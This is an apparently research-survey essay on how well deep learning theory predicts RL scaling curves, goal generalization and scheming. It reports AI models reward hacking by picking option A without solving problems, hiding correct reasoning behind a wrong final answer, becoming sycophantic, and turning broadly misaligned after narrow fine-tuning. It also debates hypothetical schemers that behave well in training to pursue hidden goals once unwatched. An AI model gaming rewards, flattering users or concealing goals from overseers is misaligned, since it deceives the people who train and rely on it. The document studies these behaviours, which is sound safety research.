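Pretraining loss has no fixed upper limit, but a success rate can't exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

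R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, which is about the value for their best recipe, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, fitted a curve of performance against compute to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and extended it to 100,000. The results followed the forecast closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model also matched its forecast, which was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000. These are substantial runs. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 hours on an older type of GPU, or 3.75%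 of its pretraining compute.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose a method by its early results could choose the wrong one. But all the forecasts were for new problems from the same dataset, and the researchers don't claim to predict performance on other tasks.

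Cheng and colleagues fitted S-curves to the first 200 training steps and extrapolated them to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable on mathematics but less so on coding and planning. They also compared the S-curve with a straight line in log compute, which Meta has used to describe the gains of its Muse Spark model. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. After that, the straight line was more accurate for the model trained only on mathematics, while the S-curve was more accurate for the one trained on mathematics and code.

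Cheng and colleagues also try to derive both curve shapes from their theory of strategies. Without a derivation, a fitted curve isn't a theoretical prediction, as is also true for pretraining loss. They assume a single training prompt and a model that can already carry out each strategy, so training changes only how it chooses among them. Under these assumptions, both curves approximate the success rate over a limited stretch of training. This is a weak test of the theory because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The derivation also doesn't give the ceiling for a real model, so developers still have to estimate it from the training run.

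## Has theory predicted how goals generalize?

A model's goals matter most in situations that its training didn't cover. In the experiments below, a model has a goal if its choices in new situations consistently favour some outcome, regardless of the model's internal workings. Researchers would like to predict that outcome from the model's training.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

A perfect theory of loss would not be enough to predict how goals generalize. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Every training string follows the rules that the numbers of a's and b's are equal and that no a follows a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, but a model can still obey the first by adding two b's. Such prompts have probability zero in the training data, so neither the training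 loss nor the test loss depends on how a model completes them.

The trained transformer balanced the letters in 43.7% of these cases, averaged over 20 runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one with data that helped the model extend the rule and one with data that hindered this. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates, so the first model's 43.7% must come from its inductive bias.

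Very rare prompts also have little effect on the loss, as the first section showed. For a simple mathematical model of text, Reizinger and colleagues prove that for any predictor that learns from examples in its prompt, there is another that doesn't and whose loss is arbitrarily close.

Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training, and no test of their outputs beforehand could reveal the difference. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x computes f(x) = x with weights (1, 1) and also with weights (10, 0.1). For the same error, a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

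### Agents that chase the wrong object

The best-known example of an agent learning an unintended goal comes from the video game CoinRun. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used RL to train an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still played competently, but it kept running to the end. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The experiment showed that it happens but didn't provide a way to calculate which goal an agent will learn.

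In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict how goals generalize. They trained small image-processing networks to move through random mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. Some training mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward. They then tested each of the 298 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often the agent reached each object first in 100 attempts per pair.

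Training didn't require the agents to have orderly preferences between objects they had never seen together, but their preferences were mostly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Their theory, which they call latent policy gradients, predicts such preferences from the training history. It gives each colour and shape a value, and the value v of an object is the sum of the two. An agent that can reach object a, object b or neither chooses a with probability

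e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)).

Training on a goal changes the values by gradient ascent on the expected reward, plus a term that stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If the goal is the only object in the maze, its value approaches a fixed level of about 1.43. A fitted matrix determines how much of the change goes to each feature, and it also lets training on one feature alter the value of another. With Brown and Young's fitted parameters, if all values start at zero and every stage runs to completion, the theory gives:

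| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

An agent trained only on red crosses mainly pursues crosses, because crosses are the most salient feature for these networks. If the agent has already learned to pursue red diamonds, a red cross starts with some value because it is red. Training on red crosses then adds less value, so the cross shape gains much less and the diamond shape keeps most of its value. The real agents showed the same pattern. A similar effect in animal conditioning is called blocking, and a 1972 model of conditioning partly inspired the theory.

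Brown and Young measured the error as a KL divergence between predicted and observed choices. In their hardest test, they fitted the theory only to agents with a single training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for uniform guessing and 0.264 for a version that uses only the last stage. The theory also predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, but only on the data it was fitted to.

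The two-stage test is a real prediction about goals under a kind of training the theory had not been fitted to. But the theory explains little about the effect of order, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.202, only slightly worse. The matrix also comes from the behaviour of similar agents and can't yet be calculated from the network's architecture. All agents used the same architecture and RL algorithm, and there was only one run per training sequence.

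### When the right answer is always A

A language model's possible goals are harder to list than colours and shapes, but Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a case with two obvious candidates in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer in position A. They then used RL to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rewarding correct answers. A model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by choosing A without solving it. They tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

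Many of the models learned to choose A. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% after training with shuffled answers. After training with the answer always in A, it scored 31% and chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The models that chose A could still do at least some of the mathematics. A language model acting as judge found that in about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was a wrong option, usually A. The rate was 6% after training with shuffled answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave rates of 19% and 0%.

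The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, up from 27%. In one moral dilemma, it chose the harmful answer 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. This restored some models, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

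The policy-gradient equation explains why the reward couldn't favour one strategy over the other, but not why Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen models learned different ones. One possible reason is that models that already solve nearly every problem get little training signal, because GRPO's weights are zero when all sampled answers score the same. The training schedule may matter too. In the first stage, models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work through problems in writing. Choosing A is easier to learn under those conditions, and the behaviour could then persist, as early goals did in the mazes. A run without the letter-only stage would test this.

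Brown and Young's theory can't settle the question yet, because applying it requires knowing how salient "position A" and "the correct answer" are for each model, and nobody has those values for a language model.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the sequences. The student then named owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. The paper also contains a theorem and an experiment with a tiny network, so it is a rare case where results from theory, a toy model and a language model seem to agree.

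The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss L, which changes its weights by Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀). The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on an arbitrary input. Let J contain the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so with squared error the student's first step is

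Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ, and therefore Δ_S · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To first order, the student's step cannot raise L, because Δ points downhill on L. The step lowers L unless the teacher's change left the teacher's outputs on that input unaffected. The input can be anything, including random noise.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as the same network, with a single weight w = 1, a task output w and an unrelated output 3w. Training on the task raises the teacher's weight to 1.1, so its unrelated output becomes 3.3. A student trained to match only this 3.3 also has to raise w, which improves its task output. The shared start matters because a student whose unrelated output was −3w would have to lower w to match 3.3, and its task output would get worse.

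The toy experiment uses a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits, and the student then imitates only the three extra outputs on images of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this 100 times. The students recognized 55% of real digits on average, with a range from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

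This experiment goes beyond the theorem, because the student takes nearly 300 steps with Adam and soon leaves the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora checked at each step whether the direction that imitated the teacher also lowered the loss on the digit task. It did in 78% of steps, although the two directions were almost perpendicular (an average cosine of 0.0075). When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student imitated the teacher just as well. The theorem's mechanism therefore causes the effect in this network, even over many steps.

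*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) rederives the one-step result with a version of the neural tangent kernel that links the extra outputs to the digit outputs. The formula also explains two findings that were already known, that transfer increases with the number of extra outputs and that noise works better than real images. The paper's experiments, too, are limited to the digit classifier.

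The language-model experiments depart much further from the theorem. The teacher prompted to favor owls has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions, although Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with fine-tuned teachers. The student trains on a filtered sample of the teacher's text, not its full output probabilities. The open-model experiments also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions of the matrix it can change.

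These departures matter. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no subliminal learning in three open models when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, the effect appeared under Adam but not under plain gradient descent, even when the student imitated the teacher about equally well under both. They mention that another group got the effect with plain gradient descent after more tuning, but they couldn't reproduce this. The theorem describes plain gradient descent on all the weights, so in these experiments the effect was missing where training best matched the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows an improvement too small to notice, so these results are consistent with it, but they mean that it doesn't explain the size of the effect.

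Blank and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns to shift its own activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference in their main test. They also forecast which of 16 animal preferences would transfer by adding each animal's direction to the untrained model's activations and measuring how often the model then named that animal. This rate correlated at 0.75 with how often the trained student named the animal.

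The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a preference for cats transferred best at LoRA rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and both disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A model trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without one. The untrained model's rate was 9%. But Nief and colleagues studied only open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works.

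All three kinds of evidence indicate that a shared starting point matters and that the student moves toward the teacher, but they agree only partly beyond that. For example, liminal training, a remedy that holds the student near its starting point early on, reduced the effect in small language models but hardly helped in Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier, where accuracy was still 49%.

### Emergent misalignment

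Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. In 2025 they reported that fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions the researchers selected and 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. Later work produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

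The researchers had no theory that predicted this. The main later account is from Soligo et al. (2026). A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to give bad advice in general, and both solutions fit the training data. To get the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues had to add a KL penalty that discouraged other changes in the model's behaviour. They found that the general solution was more efficient, reaching a low loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, meaning that its loss rose less when they disturbed the weights. This claim about inductive bias resembles the idea that training favours solutions that fill a large volume of weight space.

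In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, looking for a solution with equally low loss but less misalignment. None of the schedules produced one. This result fits the account but supports it only weakly, because changing the schedule is a mild intervention and all the runs may have found the same solution.

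Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions are unusually flat, meaning that a model could move along them while barely increasing the loss. He first identified the internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one in an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four unrelated subjects, including code, shared much of this structure. He then built a matching set of directions in weight space from models already fine-tuned into misalignment. The loss curved about seven times as strongly along these directions as along random ones, with no sign of the flatter-than-quadratic shapes that singular learning theory studies. This counts against flatness as an explanation of why the general solution is easier to reach, but not against Soligo and colleagues' direct comparison of the two solutions.

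The first set of directions seems to matter. When Nadaf blocked them throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the first set also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

It is less clear how general the "general solution" is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 ordinary user prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's internal representation lay from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harm, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the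 layer that worked best. Still, a model that had simply become "bad in general" should not show this pattern.

They also found that changing the data's format, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. The direction associated with misalignment was similar between models trained on medical advice and those trained on financial advice (a cosine of 0.77), but unrelated between models trained on medical advice and those trained on insecure code (−0.04). Nadaf's shared structure doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since he found it by prompting an unmodified model, whereas Li, Dai and colleagues compared models after fine-tuning. But the single general solution may be several solutions, each covering prompts that resemble its training data.

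Even the basic findings depend on details. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on the security-course version gave slightly more misaligned answers than those trained on plain insecure code, the reverse of the original result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

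### Which of these were predictions?

Deep learning theory predicted neither goal misgeneralization in a particular agent nor emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues explained emergent misalignment after it had been observed. Their account would become predictive if researchers used it to forecast, before training on a new dataset, whether the model would learn the narrow or the general solution.

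Subliminal learning is harder to classify. The theorem predicts that a student can learn digits from noise. Nobody would guess this from the data, but the digit classifier results support it. For language models, the theorem gives a reason for the effect and for its dependence on a shared starting point, but it didn't lead anyone to expect the effect to vanish when all the weights are trained.

The clearest forecasts come from measurements rather than general theory. Brown and Young predicted two-stage agents from one-stage agents, Blank and colleagues predicted which animals would transfer, and Li, Dai and colleagues predicted which prompts would draw harmful answers. Nadaf's forecast comes closest to deep learning theory. He calculated how much the first step of fine-tuning would shift the model toward misaligned answers on each of a set of prompts, which is the kind of quantity the neural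 tangent kernel describes. His calculation correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shift after up to 375 steps. But it mostly captured that the model's answers shift more easily on some prompts than on others, whatever the training data, and it hardly distinguished training on insecure code from training on the harmless version.

All these forecasts also start from a behaviour the researchers had already chosen to measure, so none of them could have shown that training on insecure code was likely to make a model praise dictators.

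## Can arguments about scheming rest on this theory?

The forecasts in the last section all started from behaviour that researchers could measure, but scheming is hard to study this way. A scheming model behaves well in training because doing so serves a goal its developers did not intend, so it looks just like a model with the intended goal. Arguments about the likelihood of scheming therefore often rest on general claims about training, including the claims about simplicity and volume in earlier sections.

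### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, set out the best-known argument of this kind in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, the model can earn a high reward because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. Each of these motives requires a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, as long as it works out that earning reward now will help it achieve that goal. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

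Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts that it works as it stands, because it assumes that training is about equally likely to pick each model on the list. But training may favor some models over others, just as someone in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food.

Strong selection can also overcome a large number of scheming goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel the schemers' advantage. Large training runs have hundreds of thousands of steps. But the reward can't rule out schemers if they give the same outputs in training as non-schemers. Something else has to select against them, such as the extra computation they use for scheming or an inductive bias.

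Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn a high reward, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that pursue goals and understand their own situation.

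### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion everyone knows is false. For a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999, there are 10⁸ possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^(10⁸) different functions from problems to answers.

In the experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 addition problems. There are 19,999^(10⁸ − 992) functions that get all 992 right, one for each possible way of answering the other 99,999,008 problems. A function drawn at random from this set would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. If we judged by counting functions, we would therefore expect the network to fail on almost every problem outside its training data, but actual networks generalize to new addition problems.

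Belrose and Pope describe image classifiers that researchers deliberately trained to fit their training images almost perfectly but do no better than guessing on test images. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, so it can't be drawing at random from all the functions that fit the training data.

This defeats the strict argument if the items on its list are functions, but it weakens the hazy one less. Carlsmith replied that it might have been reasonable to expect these networks to overfit before anyone had trained them. We can learn about scheming from the fact that they generalize only if we know which property training favors in a solution, and whether schemers have it. A schemer isn't overfitted in the usual sense, because it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

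Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't support such a low number, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope offer such evidence separately, and we discuss it below.

The two sides also have partly different kinds of training in mind. Alex Turner limited his similar criticism of counting arguments to pretraining followed by light fine-tuning, and explicitly excluded training that makes models pursue goals. Carlsmith's estimate concerns models trained on long and varied tasks. Frontier developers now use a lot of RL on such tasks, so Turner's criticism covers less of what they do than it did in 2024.

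### What should we count?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is never sound. He instead counts programs, written as strings of bits. If all programs are N bits long and a behaviour needs k particular bits, the other bits are free to vary, so 2^(N−k) programs produce it. Behaviours that need fewer bits are therefore produced by far more programs.

In the addition example, storing one answer takes about 14.3 bits, so a table of 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, programs that add outnumber programs that look up the answers by about 2¹³²⁰⁰ to one. A count of programs correctly predicts that the learner will generalize, so the parody doesn't work against this version of the argument.

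Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has described how such a count could still favour schemers. Many more programs have goals like "the goal is aardvarks" or "the goal is abacuses" than have "the goal is helpfulness". In the terms used above, a helpful program needs g bits to specify the right goal. In a schemer those bits can take almost any value, but it may need m extra bits to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Schemers then outnumber helpful programs by 2^(g−m) to one. If g = 50, the ratio is about a million to one in favour of schemers when m = 30, and about a million to one against them when m = 70.

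Nobody knows the value of m or g. Byrnes argues that a very capable model would already be able to plan and deceive, which would make m small. But a capable model would also already have a concept of helpfulness, so g might only need to cover pointing to that concept. Carlsmith estimates that if a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, pointing to a typical one takes at most about 50 bits.

The count also assumes that a model stores its goal in one place, separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely. They think a trained network has many habits that different situations activate, and that a "goal" is just our description of the pattern. They point out that keeping the machinery ready for any possible goal would take a lot of resources, while training rewards only what helps with the actual tasks. If they are right, a model may have no separate place to hold an arbitrary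 goal. Brown and Young's maze agents had fairly consistent preferences, but this doesn't settle the question, because either design can produce them.

This argument relies on more than theorists have shown when it moves from programs to networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size and structure rather than searching through programs, and no one has proved that the solutions it finds correspond to the shortest programs.

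### An argument nobody has made

Hubinger accepted that a count over programs is a poor model of deep learning. He said one should replace it with whatever prior (the probability of each solution before training) comes closest to deep learning while still being simple enough to reason about. Belrose answered that theorists already have such a prior, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), which describes random networks of infinite width, and that the neural tangent kernel can add the effects of training. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception. Belrose asked him to make such an argument and said she had never seen one.

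In a toy version of such an argument, a positive output means that a network behaves acceptably, and a negative output means that it doesn't. Under the NNGP, the outputs of random networks in any two situations are jointly Gaussian. Suppose both outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is c. If training fixes the output in the first situation at 1, the output in the second has mean c and variance 1 − c². The share of networks that misbehave in the second situation is then 2% for c = 0.9, 28% for c = 0.5 and 50% for c = 0.

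This is a valid count, and it allows for generalization, because networks that behave well in one situation tend to behave well in similar ones. But the result depends on c. The NNGP has no feature learning, so its c can't reflect anything a language model has learned, for example about the difference between an ordinary request and a real opportunity to escape its developers' control. The tangent kernel has the same problem as long as features stay frozen.

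The calculation also counts bad outputs regardless of their cause. A network that misbehaves because its training included no similar situation counts the same as one that behaved well only until it could pursue a hidden goal. Using the calculation to argue about scheming would require specifying which patterns of output, across many situations, amount to pursuing such a goal. No one seems to have published an argument of this kind since the exchange, either for or against scheming.

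Hubinger acknowledged a similar gap on the other side. He had looked for a prior that would reasonably rule out deception, but finding one seemed out of reach. He had become more hopeful about experiments than theory for resolving the question.

### Measuring volume directly

The closest follow-up came from Belrose's research group, EleutherAI. Turner had suggested that repairing the counting argument would require asking how much of weight space leads to scheming. EleutherAI describes the hypothesis that would make this question useful, namely that the odds of training reaching one kind of solution rather than another are roughly the ratio of the volumes they fill in weight space.

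In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to measure the volume around a trained network. They start from its weights, move in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by a set amount, and record the distance. They combine the distances from many directions into an estimate of the volume. Most of the volume lies along a few unusually flat directions that random sampling tends to miss, so the simple version of this method can underestimate it by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve the estimate by using statistics that the Adam optimizer already keeps to favour directions that are likely to be flat.

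For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would give nearly the same behaviour as the trained model. They also compared an ordinary image classifier with one "poisoned" as described above, so that it fitted its training data but generalized badly. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, so measuring volume, unlike counting functions, leads to the right conclusion about overfitting.

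Using it in arguments about scheming would require much more precision. Suppose a schemer and a non-schemer each have a probability like that of Pythia 31M, and we want to know whether one is ten times more likely than the other. We would need to estimate two base-10 exponents of about 360 million accurately enough to detect a difference of one. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. Their method also measures the region around one network, whereas the counting argument needs the total for all schemers.

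Even exact volumes might not be enough to support an argument about scheming. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample solutions exactly in proportion to their probability under a Bayesian prior and the loss. They suggest that Adam partly undoes the advantage of large volumes, and developers train most language models with variants of Adam. They mention detecting scheming only as a hope for the future.

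EleutherAI later tested something close to that hope on a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned models. The researchers expected that adding noise to a model's weights would change its behaviour more if the model did a lot of strategic reasoning. A larger change would mean a smaller volume. The misaligned models changed slightly less on average, and the measure separated them poorly from aligned models, whether a larger or a smaller change was treated as the sign of misalignment. Adding noise to the models' internal activations separated the two groups much better.

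Volume also did badly at spotting unusual inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its two versions scored 0.38 and 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. After these results and earlier negative ones on inductive bias, EleutherAI said it wasn't planning further work in this direction. The most direct attempt to connect volume with misalignment therefore failed, but because the misaligned models were made on purpose, the test provides little evidence about how often scheming would arise by itself.

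### Would a bias toward smooth functions prevent scheming?

Belrose and Pope also used theory to argue that scheming is unlikely. They point out that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue that it is no longer in a test.

However, a function can change sharply in rare cases and still be smooth on average. For example, suppose a function of 20 bits outputs 1 only when every bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping one bit almost never changes the output, so the function's average sensitivity is about 0.00004, compared with about 3.5 for majority on 20 bits and 20 for parity. By this measure, a model that misbehaves only when a very rare cue appears is almost as simple as one that never misbehaves.

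A smoothness bias makes a network unlikely to learn an arbitrary exception that nothing in training encourages. But a schemer's change of behaviour needn't be arbitrary, since it could follow from one consistent goal and an accurate belief about whether anyone is watching. Language models also learn to respond strongly to small changes in text, because adding "not" can reverse the right answer. A cue that is subtle in the text may be prominent in the model's learned features, which the theory of spectral bias with frozen features doesn't cover.

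The simplicity bias isn't universal either. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examined networks with random weights and found no inherent simplicity bias. Even simple networks strongly favoured some functions over others, but which ones depended on how the networks were built.

### Would scheming take too much computation?

Belrose and Pope's other theoretical argument is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits that allow thousands of dependent operations between tokens, and nobody has shown that scheming needs more.

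Carlsmith's more careful version compares the extra reasoning that scheming requires with the parameters it saves. In his example, a model has 1,000 layers and can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If it takes ten steps to work out that good behaviour serves its hidden goal, scheming uses 0.1% of the available steps. A schemer can save parameters by having a simpler goal, but he estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, or 0.0001%. He therefore guesses that scheming uses a larger share of the model's resources than it saves.

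Carlsmith takes scheming seriously, and his guess is reasonable, but he himself calls it a toy calculation of unclear relevance to real models. Deep learning theory has no result on how to trade steps against parameters. Using 0.1% of the steps might lower the reward noticeably, or not at all if those steps would otherwise go unused. A model might also settle on the policy "do well in training" once and then follow it without repeating the reasoning each time.

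### Can simplicity correct bad feedback?

Another hopeful argument is that a model with a simplicity bias might learn the intended behaviour and ignore mistakes in human feedback, if the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of most of that feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a conjecture. It cites the finding that small networks favour simple functions, and experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong language model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors.

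The argument works best for random errors. Suppose graders make 10,000 judgements and get 5% of them wrong. If the errors are random, a model needs about 2,900 bits to record which judgements were wrong, so ignoring the errors is much simpler. But if every error comes from graders preferring answers that agree with them, the model can fit all 500 errors with one short rule. A simplicity bias then helps the model learn the error. Harris and colleagues make the same distinction and name sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a likely result.

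They also ran an experiment that illustrates the problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the imagined evaluator was swayed. If all values in that range were equally likely, the two responses earned the same on average.

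The original model wrongly agreed with the user on 47.4% of problems, and after ordinary RL the rate was 47.9%. The model could surely do one-digit addition, but training didn't produce the rule "say whether the sum is right". One could reply that "always agree" is simpler still, but then a preference for simplicity wouldn't favor honesty. Studies of binary functions and small networks show that some measures of simplicity predict what training finds, but not that honesty is simpler than sycophancy in a language model.

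Harris and colleagues reduced wrong agreement to 21.6% by telling the model during training how easily the evaluator was swayed, then testing it with a description of a strict evaluator. This improvement came from extra information about the feedback, so it isn't evidence that simplicity alone corrects errors.

### Would a second training run produce the same goals?

All these arguments assume that training has tendencies strong enough to reason about. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that this may not hold for a powerful AI's preferences, which might be so "chaotic" that training the AI twice would give different results.

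The writer Zack Davis replied that deep learning has turned out to be much more regular than one might have guessed in 2006. He cited a 2018 finding by Draxler and colleagues that paths of continuously low loss connect the results of different training runs. He also cited a 2022 finding by Moschella and colleagues that different models develop such similar internal representations that one model can use another's without extra training. Finally, he argued that if outcomes were chaotic, it would be hard to explain why developers can train useful assistants.

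This is good evidence against chaos in general, but it doesn't show that goals are regular. Two networks connected by a path of low loss can still behave differently on inputs that the loss doesn't cover, as Reizinger and colleagues' transformers did with unbalanced letters. Similar representations show that two models have similar concepts, but both could understand honesty equally well while only one acts honestly. Regular training also wouldn't guarantee safety, as Davis acknowledges, because it could produce the same wrong goal every time.

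Studies that repeat whole training runs are a more direct test. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, ten at each of five sizes. Runs of the same size differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled into batches. Their average accuracy was consistent, except for two of the largest models, which had spikes in their loss. The models also went through similar stages of learning and represented grammar and meaning in similar ways.

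Their individual answers were much less consistent, and many depended on chance. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions with a score called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training and settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to only five questions in eight.

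None of the measurements concerned goals. The closest were tests of gender bias, such as checks of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. Results on these varied a lot between runs, but the researchers suspect the tests are unreliable. The models were also small and had no post-training, so they provide little evidence about goals that RL might produce.

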